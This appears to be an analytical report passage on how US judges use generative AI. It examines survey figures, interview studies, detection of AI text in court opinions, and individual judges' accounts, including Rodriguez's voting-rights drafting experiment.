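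The figures for court documents may already be out of date. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported in March that federal judges were increasingly exploring AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and hearing questions. In December, only two judges reported AI drafts of filed documents, a category that includes jury instructions. But the article draws on judges who spoke at a conference on employment law and technology, and they probably use AI more than most of their colleagues.

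Several of the fifteen "Other" answers described speeches and slides. One judge had asked Copilot for historical sources on a small country before a talk by a jurist from that country. Some judges wrote in tasks that were already on the list, such as summarising large documents, so the figures for those tasks are slightly too low. One judge wrote that they used AI only to understand the technology and added, "I do not use it in my work."

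### Whether AI helps to make decisions

Only two judges said they used AI to make decisions, and five said they used it to inform decisions. Jaitley and colleagues also grouped the fourteen tasks into broader categories, and the figure for "decision making" is higher, at 10.9%, because that category includes a third task, preparing questions for a hearing, trial or status conference.

The researchers appear to have totaled each category by adding up selections, not judges. They put "draft and edit documents" at 16.4%, or 18 of 110, and its four tasks had 8, 2, 5 and 3 selections, which add up to exactly 18. A count of judges would give the same total only if no judge chose more than one of the four tasks. The 12 selections under "decision making" are likewise 2 for making decisions, 5 for informing them and 5 for preparing questions. A judge who chose two of these would count twice, so the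 number of judges could be well under 12.

According to the paper, some tasks could have gone into more than one category. Writing questions for a hearing is one example. A judge who asks a chatbot for questions still hears the lawyers' answers and decides alone, so it seems odd to list this next to "make decisions". But the questions affect which weaknesses in a case come out. When Ho and Martin had a model write questions for an appeals panel, it gave each issue about as much attention as the parties' briefs had. Judges often use a hearing to probe what the lawyers avoided, so a judge who relied on the model's list could miss the point that should decide the case.

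Marcin Krieger, a lawyer at the firm Reed Smith, makes a stronger claim based on the low figures for decisions. He says that judges are drawing a "bright line" between finding information with AI and exercising judgment with it (Chaney, Doherty and Krieger, in *Live from Judicial Orbit*). He thinks this may be the study's most important finding.

The answers support only the conclusion that very few judges describe their own AI use as decision-making. Legal research exists to inform decisions, yet 33 judges used AI for research and only 5 said that it informed their decisions. Most of the 33 must have understood "inform decisions" to mean something more direct, such as asking a chatbot which side should win. Judges would also have more reason to be cautious in answering this question than any other. Two judges said that AI made decisions, but the survey did not ask which decisions, and they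 could have been thinking of scheduling or clicked the wrong box.

### The fifteen judges who gave conflicting answers

The survey's questions about tools and tasks give different counts of how many respondents use AI. On the tool question, 69 judges said they used at least one listed product in their work as judges. On the task question, 56 said "I don't use AI in my work", including 15 of the 69 who had reported using a product.

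If those fifteen count as non-users, the share of users becomes

(69 − 15) ÷ 112 = 54 ÷ 112 ≈ 48%

which is no longer a majority of the judges who replied. Whether "most" of them use AI therefore depends on how one counts fifteen people.

Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges may have made a mistake, or used AI so little that they did not think of it as part of their work. Infrequent use does seem to explain some of the contradictions. Seven of the fifteen judges used a tool rarely (32% of all rare users), five monthly (23% of monthly users) and three weekly (16% of weekly users), while none of the six daily users contradicted themselves. But infrequent use probably doesn't explain every case, since some weekly users also said "I don't use AI".

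One possibility is that some judges don't think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI. Suppose a judge checks whether later courts have criticised a precedent, and reads Westlaw's AI-written summary of the criticism (a feature one judge in the survey said was worth having) before opening the later opinions. This hypothetical judge might honestly answer "weekly" when shown a list of products that includes Westlaw's AI, then report no use of AI for legal research, thinking only of chatbots.

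Another possibility is that judges disagree about what counts as their work. One judge had ChatGPT draft an outline for a legal education programme but had "not used it for any case related work". That judge chose "Other" on the task list, but another who had done the same might have counted only cases as work and chosen "I don't use AI in my work". The form may have encouraged that answer, which didn't require judges to fill in a text box as "Other" did.

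The Northwestern team could help explain the conflict by publishing which tools the fifteen judges used. If most used only Westlaw's AI, the conflict is mainly about what counts as AI. If most used ChatGPT, it is more likely to be about what counts as work, or about judges who were thinking of their private use when they answered the tool question.

Until then, 61.6% is the better figure for the share of respondents who had used one of these products at work, because a product name is harder to misread than the word "AI". It does not establish that most of these judges use AI in their work, since 56 of the 110 who answered a question about this said they did not.

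Some uses fall outside both questions. One judge uses no AI tools but has a spouse who uses them and passes on research findings. Ho and Martin observe that it is unclear how a ban on AI in chambers would apply to Google, which increasingly answers searches with AI-written overviews. It is also unclear how a survey should count such searches. As more search pages and legal databases put AI text above the results, fewer judges will be able to say truthfully that they have never used AI at work, and the share who have used it will become less informative.

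### What judges say about their staff

Of the 108 judges who answered a question about others in their chambers, 39.8% said someone there used AI for legal research. The share of judges who used it for legal research themselves was 30.0%. For document review, the figures were 16.7% for others in chambers and 15.5% for judges. About 45% said nobody else in their chambers used AI at work. LawNext reports the correct percentages but wrongly describes judges as the heavier users.

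The 39.8% is a share of chambers, not of law clerks. A judge with four clerks, one of whom uses Westlaw's AI, counts the same as a judge whose whole staff uses it. Counting this way would make the staff figure higher than the judges' own even if clerks and judges were equally likely to use AI.

Judges were also answering for their staff, which survey researchers call proxy reporting. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to miss their staff's AI use than to report use that didn't happen, because chambers traditionally worked without AI and a judge may not have noticed the change. Clerks may also have reason to hide their AI use. One judge wrote that anyone caught using it would probably lose their job.

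People may use AI despite a rule against it. Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) describes how Julien Neals, a district judge in New Jersey, blamed errors in a ruling on an intern's use of AI. According to Neals, the intern's law school strictly prohibited AI in internships. The article appeared on 1 December 2025, the day the judges in the sample learned that the survey was coming. Some judges who read it may have asked their own staff about AI use before answering the survey.

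Indirect evidence from young lawyers also suggests that judges' reports of AI use are too low. ABA Journal reported in July 2026 on a survey of 1,302 people who graduated from 26 American law schools in 2022. Among those who used AI, 57% gave legal research as a main reason and 55% gave compiling and synthesising information. Nearly all of them (96%) had not used AI tools in law school, because ChatGPT came out a few months after they graduated. Many of the clerks working in December 2025 would have graduated later and had chatbots available as students. One judge expects new clerks to bring AI into the courts by a "trickle up" effect.

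The comments on staff use mention some tasks that were not on the list. Clerks used AI to translate and to draft remarks for presentations. In some chambers, they used it to check lawyers' briefs or to identify briefs that AI had written.

In the most striking comment, a clerk had AI redo a finished memo, and 10 of the 11 cases in the AI's version were fake. A failure rate that high suggests that the unnamed tool was a chatbot answering from its training alone. One memo isn't enough to tell how often such failures occurred, and a newer model with search might do much better on the same question.

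Because the human memo came first, the clerk already knew the relevant cases and could see that the AI's were wrong. A clerk who had started with the AI version would have had to look up all 11 cases to find this out. The judge knew about the experiment only because the clerk mentioned it. A clerk who had used the same tool for a real memo without telling the judge, and checked it carelessly, would not have appeared in the survey.

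### AI at home and AI at work

Judges used AI more often outside work than at work. Of the 108 who answered the question about personal use, 12 used it daily, 29 weekly, 10 monthly and 29 rarely, while 28 never used it. Daily and weekly users made up 38%, compared with 22% at work. Judges used it to plan trips, look for restaurants, draft sympathy notes and learn how to repair household appliances, and one made memes for group chats. Nearly all the tools they named were general-purpose, mainly ChatGPT and Google's AI.

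Private and professional use tend to go together. Jaitley and colleagues report that 22 judges never used AI in either setting, and the other numbers follow from the totals:

- Of the 28 judges who never used AI at home, 6 (21%) had used a listed tool at work.
- Of the 80 judges who used AI at home at least rarely, 63 (79%) had used a listed tool at work.

The researchers measured the strength of this link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible). They grouped the judges by five levels of use at home and five at work and got 0.355, which they call moderate.

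The calculation starts from what the grid would look like if home use and work use had nothing to do with each other. In that case, about 10 judges would have answered "never" to both questions (28 × 39 ÷ 108). The real number was 22. The chi-square statistic, written χ², takes the gap between the real and expected numbers in each of the 25 cells, squares it, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results. Cramér's V then rescales the total so that it can't exceed 1:

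V = √(χ² ÷ (n × (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of judges (108) and k is the number of levels (5). A value of 0.355 corresponds to a χ² of about 54, out of a maximum of 432.

A V of 0.355 means that knowing how often a judge uses AI at home helps a fair amount in guessing how often that judge uses it at work, though with plenty of room for error. It does not mean that 35.5% of judges behave the same way in both places. It also doesn't show whether judges who use AI more at home use it more or less at work, because the formula treats "daily" and "never" as labels with no order.

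Conventions differ on whether to call this "moderate". *Investigating identification disparities in forensic anthropology casework*, which uses the same statistic, counts values between 0.30 and 0.50 as medium. Another common rule lowers the thresholds for larger grids. *Use of Probiotics with Antibiotics*, a pharmacy study, uses a version under which anything above 0.25 in a five-by-five grid would count as large.

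Jaitley and colleagues also report a p-value of 0.0000043, meaning that if home and work use were unrelated, a pattern this uneven would occur by chance only about four times in a million. That figure is imprecise because 108 judges are too few for 25 cells. The usual rule, which the pharmacy study also follows, is that no more than a fifth of the cells should have an expected number below 5. Here 14 of the 25 do. The simpler comparison of users and non-users also shows a strong link, and it avoids this problem because all four of its expected numbers are above 10.

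Linna told Northwestern Engineering that a judge who uses AI privately is "more likely to use it in their professional life". The two kinds of use are correlated, but this doesn't show that trying ChatGPT at home leads a judge to use AI in chambers. A judge's general attitude to new technology probably influences both.

Differences in what judges count as AI could also account for some of the link. When asked what AI they used outside work, more than ten judges named Google searches or the AI answers that Google puts above its results. A judge who counts those answers as AI would tend to report more use both outside work and at work than a colleague who reads the same answers but doesn't count them. Seventeen judges used AI outside work but none of the listed tools at work, and one judge who puts questions to AI throughout the day wrote, "I do not ever use AI to work on my cases."

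## Other surveys and interview studies of judges

Other studies of AI in American courts in 2025 produced figures as far apart as 17% and 100%. The 17% comes from judges and staff in state and local courts, who were describing their courts. The 100% comes from 13 judges whom researchers interviewed because they were already using AI. Neither study took a random sample of federal judges, so neither figure contradicts the Northwestern survey's 61.6% or helps much in checking it.

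### State and local courts

The AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts is a joint project of the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state courts, and the Thomson Reuters Institute, part of the company that makes Westlaw and CoCounsel. Its 2025 report drew on a survey of 443 judges and court professionals in state, county and municipal courts. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, 17% said their court was using generative AI and 70% said their court prohibited AI tools. In the survey, 55% thought AI was likely to have a high impact within five years.

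MeriTalk does not give the exact wording of the questions, how the consortium found the 443 people, or how many were judges. The 17% could therefore describe mostly court administrators, and readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

The bigger difficulty in comparing it with the Northwestern figure is that respondents answered for their courts. A judge who sometimes asks ChatGPT about an unfamiliar area of law could truthfully say that the court does not use AI. A clerk might also answer "yes" for a court whose judges had never used AI, because the court uses it for other work. *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence upon the Judiciary* (Loza de Siles, 2025) describes courts that have put AI chatbots on their websites to help the public find forms, and others that use language software to copy data from filings into the docket.

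The 70% who reported a ban also had a reason not to report any use they knew of. At least 13% of respondents reported neither official use nor a ban, and judges in those courts may have been deciding for themselves whether to use AI. The figures of 17% and 61.6% do not show that federal judges use AI more than three times as much as state judges.

### Interviews with thirteen early adopters

The consortium's later study sought out judges who used AI. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* describes 13 one-hour interviews in October and November 2025, just before the Northwestern survey. The judges served in ten states, on state and federal courts, from trial courts to courts of last resort. Interviewers asked about past, current and contemplated use, and kept the answers anonymous.

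All 13 judges used AI, but this doesn't show how common AI use is among judges, because the researchers had identified them as early adopters. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* opened with "Every federal and state judge who participated in a recent survey" and mentioned only in the next paragraph that they were early adopters. A reader who stopped at the first sentence could easily think the survey was a poll of judges in general.

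The interviews are better evidence of what keen users do with AI. Judges reported the biggest gains in administrative work, such as planning legal education events and drafting speeches, though some also used AI to summarise long filings or draft written work. This fits the Northwestern survey, in which few judges used AI on documents that go into the court record. Since even enthusiasts gained most from AI in administrative work, low use for rulings is probably not only because some judges haven't tried it yet.

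All 13 agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". But a judge who had let a chatbot decide a motion would be unlikely to tell an interviewer, even anonymously.

They worried first about hallucinations, and then about privacy, particularly which documents a judge can safely upload and whether the model is open and free or closed and private. They also worried about how the public would react, whether young lawyers would fail to develop their skills, and whether self-represented litigants using chatbots would swamp the courts with longer and more frequent filings.

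Axios reports that research by Amy Cyphert, a law professor at West Virginia University, found similar worries among judges, who were concerned about privacy and confidentiality as well as hallucinations. It does not say how many judges took part or how Cyphert chose them. Butler (2026), in *Reimagining justice*, describes a consortium webinar on early adopters at which Cyphert spoke alongside Maritza Braswell, the Colorado magistrate judge, and links to the interview study. Cyphert's research may be that study, in which case Axios is reporting the worries of the same 13 people and not separate evidence.

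A confidentiality breach is harder to correct than a hallucination. A clerk can catch an invented case before the judge signs the order, but a sealed exhibit or draft ruling can't be taken back after someone uploads it to a public chatbot. A leaked draft in a merger case, for example, could move share prices.

### The American Judicature Society's national study

Loza de Siles, a law professor at the University of Hawai'i, reviewed the field for the American Judicature Society, a nonpartisan membership group that works on the integrity of the justice system. Loza de Siles read existing reports and press coverage, held listening sessions with judges and others, and analysed court opinions from 2022 to mid-2024 that dealt with AI. The study's original title called it "A National Survey", but it did not poll judges, so it has no percentage to compare with the Northwestern survey's 61.6%. The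 work began in the summer of 2024 and ended with a final report in February 2025, and the published summary is partly updated to November 2025.

It does include a count of court orders and rules about AI. State and federal courts in 20 states had issued 71 by 31 January 2025, and courts in 32 states and Puerto Rico had issued 286 by 12 November. Almost all of these apply to lawyers and self-represented litigants who use AI to write court filings. The rapid growth is therefore good evidence that judges were worried about AI text in the filings they received, but it provides very little evidence of how judges used AI themselves.

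Loza de Siles also defines AI much more broadly than the other studies do. The definition includes predictive software and older language-processing tools as well as generative AI, and Loza de Siles argues that courts pay too little attention to the first two. Under this definition, a judge who reads a computer-generated risk score before setting bail has been exposed to AI, but could truthfully answer "never" for all twelve products on the Northwestern list.

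### Why the figures differ

| Study | Participants | Selection | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaitley and colleagues | 112 federal judges | Random sample of 502, of whom 22% replied | December 2025 | The judge's own use of twelve named tools | 61.6% had used at least one |
| Consortium survey, as reported by MeriTalk | 443 state and local judges and court staff | Not reported | 2025 | Whether the court uses generative AI | 17% said yes |
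| National Center for State Courts interviews | 13 state and federal judges | Early adopters | October–November 2025 | Past, current and contemplated use | All 13 used AI |
| Loza de Siles | Judges and others in listening sessions | Not reported | 2024–2025 | AI and the courts in general | No usage figure |

A survey's result can depend heavily on whether it counts everyone who has ever used AI or only those who use it now. Among the Northwestern respondents, 61.6% reported any use, but 22% reported using it at least weekly. The lower figure is close to the consortium's 17%, but probably by coincidence, because the Northwestern question was about judges and the consortium's was about courts.

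Selection bias matters most for the interviews, because the choice of judges determined the result. Non-response may have biased the Northwestern figure upward in a similar way, but to a lesser degree.

The year of a survey matters because AI use has been growing so quickly. No study has asked the same group of judges the same question twice, but data on lawyers give some idea of the pace. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that AI use among the state's lawyers rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, an average of 16 percentage points a year. If judges' use grew at a similar rate, two otherwise identical surveys taken at opposite ends of 2025 would differ by about 15 points.

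Judges' use of AI may not follow the same curve. Among Texas lawyers who used AI, 63% used ChatGPT and 30% used Westlaw or CoCounsel. Among the 69 federal judges who had used a listed tool, the most common were Westlaw's AI (62%) and ChatGPT (46%). A lawyer can sign up for ChatGPT in a few minutes, but a judge who wants AI inside Westlaw has to wait for the court to provide it. Judges' use may therefore jump when a court provides a new tool and change little in between.

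### Looking for AI text in published opinions

No count of federal judges' AI use after December 2025 seems to have been published. Judges could provide some of this information by disclosing when AI has helped with a ruling, but at the webinar Cyphert and Braswell both opposed requiring them to. Braswell said a requirement would have "a chilling effect" when judges need to try the tools to learn about them.

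Another approach is to run published opinions through software that estimates whether a language model wrote them. This would avoid the survey's two main weaknesses, because it would include judges who don't respond to surveys and wouldn't rely on honest answers. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a pilot study of American and Chinese government documents, contrasts AI use revealed in this way with the use stated in official records. It notes that audits found substantial under-reporting in US agencies' own lists of AI uses.

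The pilot study, which was partly funded by the detection company Pangram and used its software, did not examine courts. It cites an informal March 2026 analysis by Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, that included federal opinions from the online archive CourtListener, but gives no figures for those opinions.

*The Bench-to-Bar AI Convergence* (Reynolds, 2026), an August post on the blog of the training company LearnFormula, makes a stronger claim, that an analysis of more than 2,000 recent federal appeals opinions found "emerging evidence" of AI authorship. Reynolds does not name the researchers, explain their method or give the share of opinions that showed signs of AI, so the post is only a lead to follow up. Reynolds also writes that the analysis confirms the use of AI in bench memos, but a study of opinions could not confirm this because courts don't publish bench memos.

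The topic was still live on 4 December 2026, when Lessig (2026), in *Against AI-Shaming v2*, addressed "the rise of AI written judicial opinions".

AI detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text as AI. False flags matter a great deal when AI text is rare, as it probably was in opinions in late 2025. Of the 110 judges who answered the Northwestern survey's question about tasks, only two used AI to draft documents filed in cases, and three used it to edit them. If these were five different judges, about 5% of the total, and each used AI in a fifth of their opinions, about 1% of all opinions would contain AI text, or 20 in a collection of 2,000.

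Now suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-assisted opinions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 18 of the 20 opinions that had AI help and about 20 of the 1,980 that had none. More than half of the flagged opinions would be entirely human work. The total of 38 is 1.9% of the collection, nearly double the true share. Researchers who know both error rates can correct for this:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

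Here that gives (0.019 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or about 1%. The correction works only if the false alarm rate is right for judicial opinions. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* warns that detectors can fail on kinds of writing they were not trained on, and opinions are full of stock phrases that judges copy from one case to the next. Running the detector on opinions from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would give an estimate of that rate, since nearly every flag would be a false alarm.

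Researchers can also estimate the share of AI text in a large collection without judging any single document. For example, a word might appear in 1 of every 1,000 human-written sentences and 9 of every 1,000 AI-written ones. If it appears in 1.8 of every 1,000 sentences in the collection, about a tenth of the sentences are probably AI-written, because (1.8 − 1) ÷ (9 − 1) = 0.1. In practice, researchers combine many words and find the share that best fits all of them. According to the pilot study, Liang and colleagues applied a method of this type to peer reviews written for AI conferences soon after ChatGPT came out, and estimated that language models had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text.

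Even a reliable estimate of AI-generated text in court opinions would miss most of what judges do with AI. Legal research and document review, the two most common tasks in the Northwestern survey, may leave no AI wording in the ruling. An AI draft that a clerk thoroughly rewrites may also go undetected, since many detectors miss paraphrased text.

Some AI-generated text in opinions may come from the parties' filings rather than from chambers. One in five federal complaints now contains AI-generated text, according to a study from MIT and the University of Southern California reported in The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. An opinion that quotes such a complaint at length could be flagged as AI-generated even if the judge wrote the rest without AI. Researchers can remove quotations, but passages that a judge has adapted from a lawyer's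 brief or proposed order are harder to remove.

A flag on one opinion is therefore poor grounds for accusing a judge. It can't show whether the judge, a clerk or an intern used the tool, and current detectors have trouble telling an AI draft from a human draft that AI has polished. The pilot study recommends emphasising overall trends in public reports and looking for corroboration. A steady rise in flagged text in court opinions from 2022 onwards, measured with the same detector, would be much more convincing evidence of AI use than a list of suspect rulings.

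## Judges' own accounts of working with AI

A few judges have described how they get from an upload to a ruling when they use AI, which surveys reveal little about. The fullest account comes from Rodriguez, co-author of the Northwestern survey.

### How Rodriguez prepares for a hearing

Rodriguez usually starts by uploading the filings to the tool, which produces a timeline and lists the parties' claims, according to Wu's April 2026 story in the Washington Post. He told Wu that his law clerks would otherwise spend "30, 45 minutes, an hour" on the timeline.

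In the warehouse supervisor's age discrimination case, the tool's timeline might put the dismissal on 4 March when the termination letter is dated 14 March. Anyone who opens the letter will catch that. A missing entry is much harder to notice. If the tool leaves out a January email in which the manager asked how soon the supervisor would retire, nothing in the timeline shows that the email is missing. A clerk can catch some omissions by comparing the timeline with both sides' briefs, since the supervisor's lawyer will probably emphasize that email. This doesn't help if the lawyer missed the email too, or if the supervisor has no lawyer.

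The list of claims is easier to check because a complaint usually numbers them. If the supervisor also sued for retaliation but the tool lists only age discrimination, a reader who checks the complaint will find the omission in two minutes.

Searching the whole summary judgment record for discriminatory statements, as Rodriguez suggested, is riskier because the tool might miss one, such as the manager's testimony about wanting "people with more runway". A judge may not weigh the evidence at this stage and must let the case go to trial if a reasonable jury could side with the employee, so one missed remark could end a case that a jury should have heard. The tool might also wrongly flag a remark about replacing "the old equipment", but the judge would see the error by reading the passage.

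Somebody has to read at least part of the record without the tool to catch an omission of this kind. A clerk could read the manager's whole deposition and compare it with the tool's list. If the clerk finds eight relevant remarks and the tool found six, the tool has probably missed others in the transcripts that nobody read. The request is also one-sided. To make the search fairer, the clerk could also request evidence of the company's stated reason for the dismissal.

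Before a hearing, Rodriguez might also ask AI for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. If a question rests on a false premise, such as that the supervisor admitted skipping a safety inspection, a lawyer will usually correct it in open court. This is therefore one of the safer uses, provided the judge also asks for weaknesses in the defendant's argument, so that both sides face hard questions.

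When Rodriguez has AI draft a ruling he has already decided, his knowledge of that area of law helps, because a judge who has ruled on dozens of similar motions will recognise a wrong legal standard. Bloomberg Law reported in December 2025 that he also requires his staff to check all AI-generated content against Westlaw or Lexis. This should catch invented and overruled cases, but it can't supply a fact the draft left out.

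### The voting-rights experiment

Rodriguez's confidence in these tools comes partly from an experiment he describes in his article *Judging AI* (2025). He had presided over a non-jury trial over a 2021 Texas election law, with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He loaded about a thousand documents into a secure site run by Merlin, a company that sells document-search software to lawyers.

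In one test, Rodriguez had clerks and interns summarise trial testimony and time themselves, then gave Merlin's tool a similar task. He printed an intern's summary of curbside voting beside the AI's, which took seconds to produce. The comparison was unequal because the tool drew on several witnesses, while the intern had covered one witness on one day. Rodriguez found the intern's version more focused and better suited to a draft opinion.

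He does not discuss another difference between the two summaries. The intern noted that curbside voting "may take upwards of 45 minutes" and that a private helper must sign an oath under the new law. The AI summary omits both facts. It includes testimony that curbside voting is as secure as voting indoors, and a passage on drive-through voting, which is a different procedure. A judge could click every link in the AI summary, find that each supports the text, and still not learn about the wait or the oath.

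Rodriguez then asked the tool to draft part of a ruling, but only after he had published his own ruling on the same claims, which he kept out of the uploaded documents. The first request was about the plaintiffs' claim that a restriction on paid canvassing near mail-in ballots violated their freedom of speech. Merlin's tool used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to write 1,685 summaries of the documents and then a 12-page answer based on them. Only two or three pages were relevant. The rest covered other parts of the law and parties who were not challenging the restriction, some of whom were no longer in the case.

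The draft applied strict scrutiny, the same demanding legal standard that Rodriguez had used. He suspected it did so only because the plaintiffs, who argued for that standard, had filed more briefs than the defendants. If he was right, the tool arrived at the correct standard for a bad reason, and checking the draft's citations would not have revealed the problem.

For the second attempt, Rodriguez asked only for findings of fact and wrote a much longer prompt that named the parties and listed the topics. He called the results "impressive". The ten-page result included specific and accurate examples, such as an organisation that had cancelled its candidate forums.

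However, Rodriguez wrote the prompt on the assumption that the restriction had limited the plaintiffs' speech, which was one of the things they had to prove. He asked for a comprehensive review of the evidence from all parties, but also for conclusions "showing how Section 7.04 has limited the plaintiff organizations' free speech". The prompt had no heading for testimony that the restriction had changed little. Rodriguez acknowledges that he had to "bake some judgments and assumptions" into it, and he could do so because he had already decided the claims.

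This weakens his best-known estimate of the time saved. He told Bloomberg Law that with these tools a ruling that took ten months could have come out in two. But he wrote the successful prompt after spending those ten months on the case. A judge new to the record would not know which parties and topics to list, and would have to read the record to find out or trust the tool to identify them. Nobody has tried the two-month schedule on a comparable pending case.

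The chronology estimate is more believable because the task is small, but it also leaves out the time needed to check the result. If a timeline has 40 entries and a clerk takes 30 seconds to verify each, checking takes 20 minutes and reduces the saving from 30–60 minutes to 10–40 minutes.

Newer models handle long records much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, so the sprawling first draft is poor evidence of how the tools available in December 2026 perform. A one-sided prompt could still produce one-sided findings. Rodriguez wrote in *Judging AI* that he did not use AI to draft orders filed in a case, and would not at the time, but by April 2026 he sometimes did.

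### Other judges, other uses

Bloomberg Law reported in March 2026 that Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, had used AI to research a question that came up during a hearing. He called himself "a little bit of a power user". This use is risky because a judge has little time to read full opinions while the lawyers wait. Porcelli could reduce the risk by ruling later, or by reading the AI's answer aloud and asking both sides to correct any mistakes.

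Another federal judge has barred lawyers from doing something similar in her court. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reported on 1 December that she had caught a lawyer answering her questions with a chatbot. A judge who doubts a lawyer's answer can ask where it came from, which a lawyer can't easily ask a judge.

Maritza Braswell, the Colorado magistrate judge, called AI "integral to my work" in a January 2026 article (Braswell, *Judges On AI*). She uses it, for example, to turn legal jargon into plain language when she has 15 minutes to explain something complex to a self-represented litigant. The AI's explanation could leave out an exception or a deadline, and a litigant without a lawyer is unlikely to notice, so Braswell has to catch the error herself. She can do this because she already knows the law she is explaining. In a webinar that Butler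 describes, she said she does not use AI for the plain-language summaries she offers with her written decisions.

She also keeps a project containing the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, her district's local rules and standing orders. She instructs the tool to answer only from a rule, cite the rule every time and say when it can't answer. The citation makes a wrong answer quick to check, but it won't show that a different rule contains an exception or that the uploaded copy is out of date.

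Braswell worries more about bias than about invented cases. She says that if a judge asks an AI tool for the legal framework in an employment discrimination case, the tool may draw more on articles written for employers, because larger firms publish more. Rodriguez suspected the same of the plaintiffs' briefs in his trial. In both examples, the side that produced more text would have more influence over the answer, even if every source is real. Braswell asks the tool for contrary views, but this works only if she remembers to ask and contrary material is available to the tool.

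Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in San Diego, uses AI to create timelines and to summarize transcripts before settlement conferences. Bloomberg Law reports that she also uses it for first drafts of orders. In cases with technical issues, she asks AI what questions a judge should put to the parties. "Some of it is junk, right?" she says in ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*, but she finds that evaluating the suggestions helps her think. She and her clerks also use AI to check for hallucinated cases before they issue an order.

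Alan Albright, a district judge in the same court as Rodriguez, wrote in July 2026 about how AI could help with administrative work and with organising materials before hearings and opinions. His article, also in the *Judges On AI* series, presents this as a way to free judges' time for contested issues. Organising exhibits involves choosing headings, which can affect what a judge reads. If the tool files an email about retirement under "benefits" instead of "reasons for dismissal", a judge preparing for a discrimination hearing may never open it.

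The state judges in Wu's story go further into legal analysis. Samantha Jessner of the Los Angeles County Superior Court, which is testing a tool called Learned Hand, asks it for the controlling California authorities on a subject. Its links let her check each case it lists, but she needs a separate search to find one it missed. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, comes close to asking a tool which side is right. He has it analyse the law in the parties' pleadings, and it reports whether an argument rests on good law. His court is testing tools on old and active cases. The old ones are the better test, because the court can compare the tool's answer with a judge's ruling made without it.

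Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, instead published his exchanges with chatbots in a 2024 concurring opinion. He had asked them for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", a disputed word in an insurance case. Daniel Ho of Stanford objects that chatbots are not "a lookup engine for American English", because developers tune them to give certain kinds of answer (The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, 2026). Ho could make that objection because the exchanges were public, whereas nobody outside chambers can examine a private timeline in the same way.

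### Why the public accounts lean positive

These judges chose to talk about AI, and many of them know one another. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, founded the Judicial AI Consortium with Rodriguez and Braswell, and he and Goddard both helped write guidelines on judges' use of AI. Goddard also reviewed *Judging AI* before publication. Their accounts are therefore not independent evidence that the tools work well. Like the interviews with early adopters, they show what keen users can do with the tools, but not what an average chambers would get from them.

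Judges who gave up on AI are much harder to find. The closest named example is Julien Neals, the New Jersey judge who banned generative AI from legal research and drafting in his chambers after an intern used AI. He has not described trying it himself. The survey respondent who stopped exploring AI is anonymous. No named federal judge seems to have published an account of using AI for several months and dropping it because it saved too little time.

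Some judges have never used AI in their work. In June 2026 a federal judge in Connecticut told lawyers that his clerks may not use generative AI for legal research and his interns may not use it at all (Steele 2026, *'Read The Cases'*). Patton, a Chicago judge who had spent a year promoting AI education, told Law360 that many colleagues remained wary of AI and that some called using it "cheating".

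Judges who speak openly about using AI can also draw criticism. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal described Rodriguez's use of AI in a case about Texas election law. The next month the Fifth Circuit decided an appeal from his ruling on the canvassing restriction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reproduces a footnote in which Judge Edith Jones mentioned the Journal interview, said she was uncertain whether it concerned the same case, and warned against a public perception that judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools".

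eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous Thinking of a Luddite Judge* (2026) defends Rodriguez on the ground that he ran the evidence through AI only after he and his clerks had finished their own work. The defence is right about the draft ruling. But *Judging AI* also says that his chambers used Merlin's search to find exhibits and testimony, and that he used the AI summary of curbside voting as a "launching point" for finding evidence. The case involved two dozen provisions and more than one ruling, and the article does not say which ruling that work contributed to. The author of the defence, who knows Rodriguez from conferences, does not mention it. A judge with a less flattering story about AI will have noticed how an appeals court treated a fairly careful one.

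### "I decide first, then the tool drafts"

Wu states clearly that Rodriguez decides before he asks for a draft, but the order is less clear for Jessner and Patterson. In one published version of the story, all three judges say that they don't rely on AI to decide and that it gives them a starting point for a ruling. Another version, *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026), adds the words "after they decide".

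A judge who reads a persuasive draft before deciding may settle on its result without seriously considering the alternative, which Rodriguez calls becoming "anchored" to the AI's response. A judge who has already decided to deny the company's motion will immediately notice a draft that grants it. The rule of deciding first also keeps responsibility clear, since the judge can explain the result without referring to the tool.

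Deciding before AI drafts the order protects much less if AI has already shaped what the judge knows about the case. Suppose the tool leaves the manager's retirement email out of both the timeline and the list of discriminatory statements. The judge reads both, concludes there is no evidence of age bias, and decides to grant the company's motion. The tool then drafts an order that matches the decision, and every case it cites is real. The judge can truthfully say that the decision came before the draft, but it was based on summaries that omitted the email, which should have changed the decision.

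A judge can also decide the result without deciding all the reasons for it. A judge might conclude that the supervisor should lose because the manager who made the remarks had no part in the dismissal. The draft might add that the remarks were too old to count, which the judge never considered. If the addition reads well, it may stay in, and lawyers in later cases will quote it. A judge who already believes in the result is less likely to question an argument that supports it.

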